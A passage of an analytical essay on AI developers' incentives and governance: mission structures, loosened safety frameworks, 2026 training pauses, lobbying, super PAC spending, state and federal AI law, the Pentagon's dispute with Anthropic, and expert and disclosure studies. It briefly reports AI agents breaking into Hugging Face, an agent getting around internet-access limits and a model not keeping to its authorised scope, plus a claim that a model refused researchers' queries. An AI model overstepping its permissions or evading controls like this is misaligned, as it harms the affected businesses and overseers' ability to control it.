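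Employees can also press for caution. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and moved to Anthropic. Because researchers are scarce, developers have some reason to keep those who care about safety. People who argue that companies drift from their safety promises under commercial pressure also don't say when the drift should appear, so they can dismiss any costly act of restraint as temporary.

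Defenders of mission-controlled companies can point to Bosch, Patagonia, Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which are long-lived and controlled by foundations or trusts. Fried and Reiter reply that Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors to disappoint, and that at Hershey and Novo Nordisk the mission mostly aligns with profit. A frontier AI developer has outside investors and a mission that could require it to stop selling its best product.

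A better defence is that these structures can be useful even if they fail under some pressures. They let directors turn down a high bid or delay a product without breaching a duty to shareholders, which an ordinary board has less freedom to do. Gadinis adds that a listed company must publish more and answer more questions than a private one. Yet Fried and Reiter expect little public benefit unless most developers adopt such structures, because companies without them will take up whatever the adopters give up.

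### How safety frameworks changed

A charter leaves nearly everything to the directors' judgement. Safety frameworks were meant to be more specific, by committing a developer in advance to act if tests showed a certain level of danger. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened important promises.

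| Subject | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next safety level | Define ASL-4, with warning signs to test for, by the time a model reaches ASL-3 (2023) | General capability thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed warning signs (May 2025) |
| Anthropic's pauses | Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor (February 2026) |
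| OpenAI's response to rivals | Release a model only if its remaining risk is medium or lower (2023) | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy lacked a promise about ASL-4 that the 2023 version had made. Anthropic answered that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had published a marked-up copy of the changes. Both points are fair, since the company wrote its first policy before anyone had much experience with tests for these safety levels. But readers had to open the marked-up copy to learn that Anthropic had removed the promise, which it did before the promise would have taken effect.

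The revision of February 2026 was more important. Semafor reported it in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the news site Transformer called it "The end of voluntary pauses". A serious argument for the change is that a company that is careful alone may just lose the market, as in the two-developer game. But the promise now applies only if Anthropic has a large enough lead, which may seldom happen, since Amodei himself says that only a few months often separate the leading American developers.

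The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more conditions. Before lowering a requirement, the company says it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would make each of these judgements itself, while losing customers to the rival. The clause also gives one developer a reason to relax its requirements when another is careless.

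### What developers held back in 2026

Within months of Anthropic's revision, developers began to accept delays that their frameworks may not have required. OpenAI's delays mostly came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it said it had paused some reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

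OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September with restricted access (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). This is a weaker example of restraint than Meta's delay, because companies often release a product to a few customers first.

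On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company would use the time to protect its models from theft and raise its standards for their behaviour, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

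Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". It adds that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Customers therefore still had new products to buy.

### Commitment, reaction or advantage

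OpenAI's pauses look mainly like a response to incidents. They followed failures within weeks, and a company whose agents have just attacked another business would face pressure to act whatever its charter required. OpenAI still gave something up by pausing, and it could have done less. But the pauses are better evidence that a public failure changes a developer's incentives than that OpenAI would have paused without one.

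Some of the restraint also made commercial sense. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. For them, a model that goes beyond its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, is a defective product, and withholding it may have protected sales. Anthropic's shares rose 8% to $99 around the time it announced its delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times. A one-day price change can have many causes, but investors did not obviously punish the company.

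Anthropic's November delay is the strongest evidence of real commitment. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that may be only a few months, and the company took skilled people away from building models. It did this even though its revised framework gave it an excuse to carry on and Mowshowitz had read its filing to mean that it would not slow down alone.

There are two reasons to interpret this delay cautiously. Amodei announced it on the last day of the month in which training was due to start, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready on time. OpenAI had also paused work and withheld a model that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by waiting than it would have in a close race against a rival going at full speed.

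It is also hard to attribute this restraint to the companies' charters, because Meta delayed a model too and has neither a public benefit duty nor a trust. Managers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic announced the restraint themselves, so these cases did not test whether a trust or a safety committee could force a delay on managers who opposed it. Anthropic's structure may have made Amodei's decision easier by protecting him from shareholders, but it would have protected him just as well if he had decided to go ahead.

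Anthropic has said that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more convincing evidence of commitment if a competitor had released a stronger model in the meantime, because Anthropic would then be giving up customers for a pause that its own framework no longer called for.

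## Lobbying, election money and lawmaking

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a law could make all developers slow down. AI companies therefore have a large stake in what legislatures do. Some spend money to oppose new rules, and others to support them.

### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $500 million of harm a year, spread evenly over 250 million adults, and would cost five companies $60 million each a year. The rule would save $200 million a year more than it costs. But each adult would gain only $2 a year, too little to justify an evening spent reading the bill, and would get the $2 whether or not they campaigned for it.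 Each company could spend almost $60 million a year to stop the rule and still save money.

Another economist, George Stigler, argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them, such as licensing rules that keep out new competitors. *Regulatory capture* means steering rules or regulators towards the interest of the industry they govern. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By this definition, failed lobbying is not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence.

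Olson's argument is weaker when ordinary people face a large and visible cost. Households beside a planned data centre may all worry about their electricity bills. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By contrast, the benefits of testing AI models for dangerous abilities are spread much more thinly.

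### How companies reach policymakers

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which issues policymakers take up | 15 |
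| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's classic case was an industry that wanted strict ones. Most also did not think American AI policy had been captured so far. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), where they consider the companies' influence a significant threat to the rule of law.

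The interviews show which channels experts noticed, but not how much those channels changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. This avoided an obvious bias but excluded the people who know most about the companies' lobbying.

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may send in comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final version. Outsiders can examine this channel directly. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Companies' comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical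 material.

This result is evidence against one form of capture in one public channel. Companies can still make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues also measured what commenters supplied, not how agencies used it. The earlier research they review on agencies' use of comments is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, covering 854 rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

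### The 2026 midterm elections

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In 2026, two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

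Public First wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning. *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

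NDTV Profit gave these totals just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races still had no declared winner.

| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |

Stan cites a much lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The figure is probably lower mainly because it covers only House and Senate seats. It would leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. The networks' own totals may also include staff, research and general advertising.

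The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost in June. Sledge puts the combined sum at $21.3 million, 42% of everything the two networks spent in primaries.

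But Leading the Future's opponents outspent it in that race, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network defeated one author of AI regulation but did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. The victory also cost the network donations. Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

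In South Carolina, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Reports of the AI money behind Graham differ mainly because they count different committees. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent over $2 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, gives a total of $4.8 million, which includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the Leading the Future network. NDTV Profit's figure of "more than $4.1 million" is consistent with the larger total and may come from earlier filings.

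Graham's defeat is weak evidence that AI money backfires. In the same election, Democrats took control of the Senate and won at least 259 House seats, including many where AI groups had spent little or nothing. She might have lost by more without the advertisements.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. A group that supports 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning each and 8 with a 25% chance each can expect about 41 victories out of 48, even if its money changes no votes. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A more informative count would separate races by how close forecasters expected them to be, as White does in *Election results*,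 but the candidates who attract money may still differ from those who don't.

Giving to a safe candidate can still make sense for a donor who wants access. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the group described the supporters as donors. Evidence that donations change votes is weaker. A 2003 review by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found that in about three-quarters of the tests it covered, donations had no detectable effect on legislators' votes or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. Those studies mostly concerned ordinary donations, which are far smaller than what a super PAC can spend.

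A super PAC may also hope to frighten legislators it has not targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate lawmakers out of acting on AI safety. If it succeeded, some bills would never be introduced, and spending records would not show that effect. But fear of voters can also push lawmakers to act. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after accepting Leading the Future's help.

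Researchers could test whether the money changed policy by comparing the later votes of legislators who received support with those of legislators who did not but had similar districts and earlier views. The new Congress has not yet cast those votes.

### What happened to California's bill

Two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener allow a rare comparison. The first, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken its enforcement, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

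The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed Wiener's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. That law mainly requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement and mandatory audits.

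SB 53 is also aimed at the largest developers, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53. A better explanation is that SB 53 left out the costlier duties, which companies had fought. Even so, the comparison does not prove that lobbying caused the veto. Several Democratic members of Congress and some academics had also opposed SB 1047, and an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended focusing on transparency.

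### The fight over federal pre-emption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them (pre-emption). The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For the June draft, it also uses Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

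| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order against "onerous" state AI laws | It created a task force to challenge them in court and made those states ineligible for some broadband money |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill combining a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of leading developers | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
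| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | The commission asked for public comment |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

Blocking a federal law is usually easier than passing one, because a bill needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. That helps companies that want no federal safety rules. But a federal statute to pre-empt state laws faces the same obstacles, which have so far stopped the industry from getting one.

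Pressure on state lawmakers had mixed results. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on pending lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department. The suits may have contributed to the change, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

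The argument for one national rule does not depend on the industry's motives. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, says that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that states can test different approaches and that a three-year freeze is too long when AI changes so quickly. A federal minimum that lets states go further would address Fiefia's concern but leave much of Schruers's unresolved. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

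### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The main duties were to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In July 2026, an amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

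In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly called for a two-year pause. Lawmakers then granted delays of 16 and 12 months. However, the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which gave lawmakers a reason to postpone the duties even without lobbying. The same amending law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it did more than make concessions to industry. The documents establish that companies asked for a delay and that lawmakers granted one, but showing that the request caused the delay would require evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have kept the original dates.

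Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that counting such concessions misses a deeper influence. They say European and international AI rules favour business from the start because they treat growth and innovation as the main goals. This could be true even if no lobbyist changed a line, which also makes the claim difficult to test.

### Weaker rules or rules that burden rivals

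One common account is that AI companies want weaker rules from lawmakers to save money. Another is that leading companies favour strict rules because those rules burden their rivals more. For example, a requirement that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $60 billion, but 40% for a start-up that earns $50 million.

The accounts make different predictions. A company that wants to save money would oppose costly duties on itself and welcome exemptions, while one that wants to burden its rivals would support duties with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small developers. On this test, the opposition to SB 1047 looks like an attempt to avoid costs. The companies that supported SB 53 gained little protection from start-ups, because the bill's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER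 Act is also limited to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

A large developer could still gain an advantage over other large developers. Anthropic already publishes safety policies, so a law that requires them costs it less than it costs a competitor that has none. Anthropic may also sincerely think such laws are necessary, and it may want a common rule to relieve some of the pressure to race. Its support for SB 53 is compatible with all three motives. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be stronger evidence that it was acting in the public interest. Internal emails could help establish a company's motives, as could comparing its public statements with the amendments it requests in private.

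Accusations of regulatory capture can serve a commercial purpose. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for the practice of companies warning of capture in order to defeat regulation. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Established groups outside the AI industry could also use a regulator to protect themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, health care providers and teachers among the groups whose economic interests AI may threaten.

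### Governments' own incentives

Governments have reasons to go easy on AI companies even when nobody lobbies them. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A state that regulates alone may fear investment will move elsewhere, and companies benefit from encouraging that fear whether or not they would leave. The 2025 executive order added a financial penalty by putting broadband money at risk.

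Rivalry with China is another common reason for avoiding rules that might slow American developers. Officials may sincerely believe that falling behind would be dangerous, but they have not acted on that belief consistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Supporters say such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Rivalry can therefore be used to justify either selling chips or withholding them, so it cannot by itself explain which policy a government chooses.

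### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can penalise a developer for being cautious. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Talks over how the military could use its Claude models later broke down. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

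In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department argues that a model with built-in limits might refuse to work during an operation, which could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department cited as evidence an agency where Claude had refused researchers' queries and a possible operation that Anthropic had said its terms of use did not allow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic also prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic describes.

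Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It says the designation was retaliation for its public views on safety and estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority in Washington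 held that the second law does not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought that it does.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), criticises that finding and points out that the government kept working with Anthropic after the designation, which fits poorly with an urgent danger.

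Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but the California ruling still blocks the wider measures against the company.

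A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose product may refuse a lawful order, and many people would rather have elected governments than companies decide how to fight. But the designation goes further than ending a contract, because the Pentagon can also tell its other contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A developer considering similar limits now also has to weigh losing that business. It is not yet known whether any developer has dropped a safeguard for this reason.

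## What experts, employees and company disclosures report

People inside a company may know that it dropped a safeguard to keep a customer, or released a model early to beat a rival, long before any public record shows it. Some employees have spoken up about such pressures. Researchers have also surveyed experts on AI's risks and studied what companies publish about those risks.

### A survey of 272 experts

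*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Of those who named their type of employer, about two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked for frontier developers.

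The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they read how others had answered and why, and could change their own ratings. 214 experts completed the three rounds.

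For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points would estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.45. Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, affordable ones. The table gives the four risks with the highest average severity.

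| Risk | Average severity without new measures | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance of catastrophe with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. "Governance failure" means rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI. Experts put the chance that governance failure leads to catastrophe at about 14%, though it was not among the five most severe risks.

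The experts were fairly optimistic that practical measures could make a race less dangerous. One suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another, but was less confident about rivalry between countries. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

Only the 68 people who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics rated how severe that risk is. When all 272 people chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. People who study competition may consider it more dangerous than their colleagues do. Or the others may have worried just as much about a race but chosen the harms it might lead to, such as cyberattacks.

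The categories overlap for the same reason. One expert wrote that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", and another called governance failure a direct cause of racing. If a developer rushed out a model that helped someone build a weapon, the resulting deaths could count under at least four of the 24 risks. The percentages therefore cannot be added together, and they do not show how much of the total danger comes from competition.

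The survey's estimates may also be too high. The researchers invited 826 people through their database and participants' referrals, and only 163 completed the survey. People who were already worried may have been more likely to accept. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low, since a loss of $100 billion was enough. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's salary of $100,000, the total would meet the threshold, even if society as a whole was better off. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Because a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe, this doesn't mean that each of those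 risks had a 10% chance of causing a million deaths.

### Who the experts thought should act

The experts assigned the highest responsibility for nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility. The groups best placed to prevent the harm would therefore mostly not suffer it. The same is true in aviation, but Saeri and colleagues think AI so far has few rules like those that push aircraft manufacturers to protect passengers.

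The responsibility score combined whether someone should act, whether they could, and whether they help cause the harm, so a high score for developers does not show which of these the experts meant. Some experts disagreed about who is to blame. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that someone who uses it to do harm is more responsible than its maker. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about values.

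Experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable. Their answers were close enough to count as a consensus in 81% of the ratings where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, they differed most over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

### What large companies say about AI risks

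A second study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value, plus 100 drawn at random from the next 900. It drew on 539 documents, including an annual report from every company and any AI policies, sustainability reports and web pages that discussed AI's risks.

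They searched these documents for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfake", and extracted about 7,000 passages. A language model, GPT-5.2, marked the passages in which a company acknowledged a risk from AI. A general reference to "privacy concerns" did not count. A person then checked the evidence for each company and risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with the human coders at least as well as they agreed with one another.

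Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 did not either, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Among the top 100, the most commonly named risk was discrimination, with 41 companies, followed by cyberattacks and weapons, with 35. Seven named governance failure, and none named competitive dynamics or power centralisation. Overall, companies were no more likely to mention the risks that the experts considered most severe than others.

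Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one safety measure and 68 acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three described measures without naming a risk. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure to a risk, but the companies rarely gave enough detail. For example, if a bank writes that AI could make unfair lending decisions, and elsewhere that it has an AI ethics committee, a reader cannot tell whether the committee reviews lending decisions. The study therefore cannot show how many of the risks that companies name have a measure against them.

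Companies may prefer to write about risks to their own finances and leave out risks to others. Earlier research on American annual filings found that companies discussed mainly legal and competitive concerns. But a company can warn investors that it may lose customers to a rival without admitting that competition might lead it to release something unsafe.

Companies may also leave out a risk for more innocent reasons. A food manufacturer has little reason to discuss a race between AI developers, and most companies face no rule specifying which AI risks to report. A company may also manage a risk well without writing about it. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if the experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, which suggests that relevance matters. Even so, companies in sectors considered "extremely vulnerable" to a risk left it out 77% of the time.

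The sample omits OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company when Saeri and colleagues chose it in December 2025. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only 2 acknowledged misalignment. But Saeri and colleagues excluded reports on individual models, where developers often publish their tests for misalignment, so the gap may partly reflect where companies put the information.

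Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and link each measure to the risk it addresses. They cite the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after they had to report them. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Companies that report emissions have to give figures that can be compared from year to year, but a company can admit, without measuring anything, that AI may discriminate.

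### What companies publish research on

Companies also choose which dangers to research and what to publish. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to sort the papers and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

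Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The table gives their counts per 1,000 papers because the universities published more than twice as many.

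| Topic | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Factual and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their publications to medicine and misinformation than universities did, but about twice the share to errors. Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, since customers notice errors and may leave, while misinformation often harms someone else. Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies have little reason to publish evidence that could be used against them in court.

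Yet universities, which do not sell chatbots, studied flattery, persuasion and addiction hardly more than companies did. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on the risk that users become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them. One reason may be that companies keep conversation records private, so academics cannot see how people use chatbots. If so, the companies' interest in secrecy could limit academic research as well as their own.

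Beliefs also influence what researchers study. Strauss and colleagues say that much corporate safety research grew out of concern about existential risk, which leads people to look for danger in the model itself more than in how businesses use it. A researcher who believes a future system could escape human control may neglect today's medical chatbots for reasons unrelated to profit. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at universities, and most of the companies' papers on these topics were about aligning and testing models before release.

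The keyword search would miss a paper on emotional dependence that used none of the chosen words, and it would count a paper about predicting share prices as research on finance. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The search also covered only published work, so it would miss any research on a danger that a company had done thoroughly but kept to itself. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have been holding back research for competitive reasons.

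### What employees have asked for

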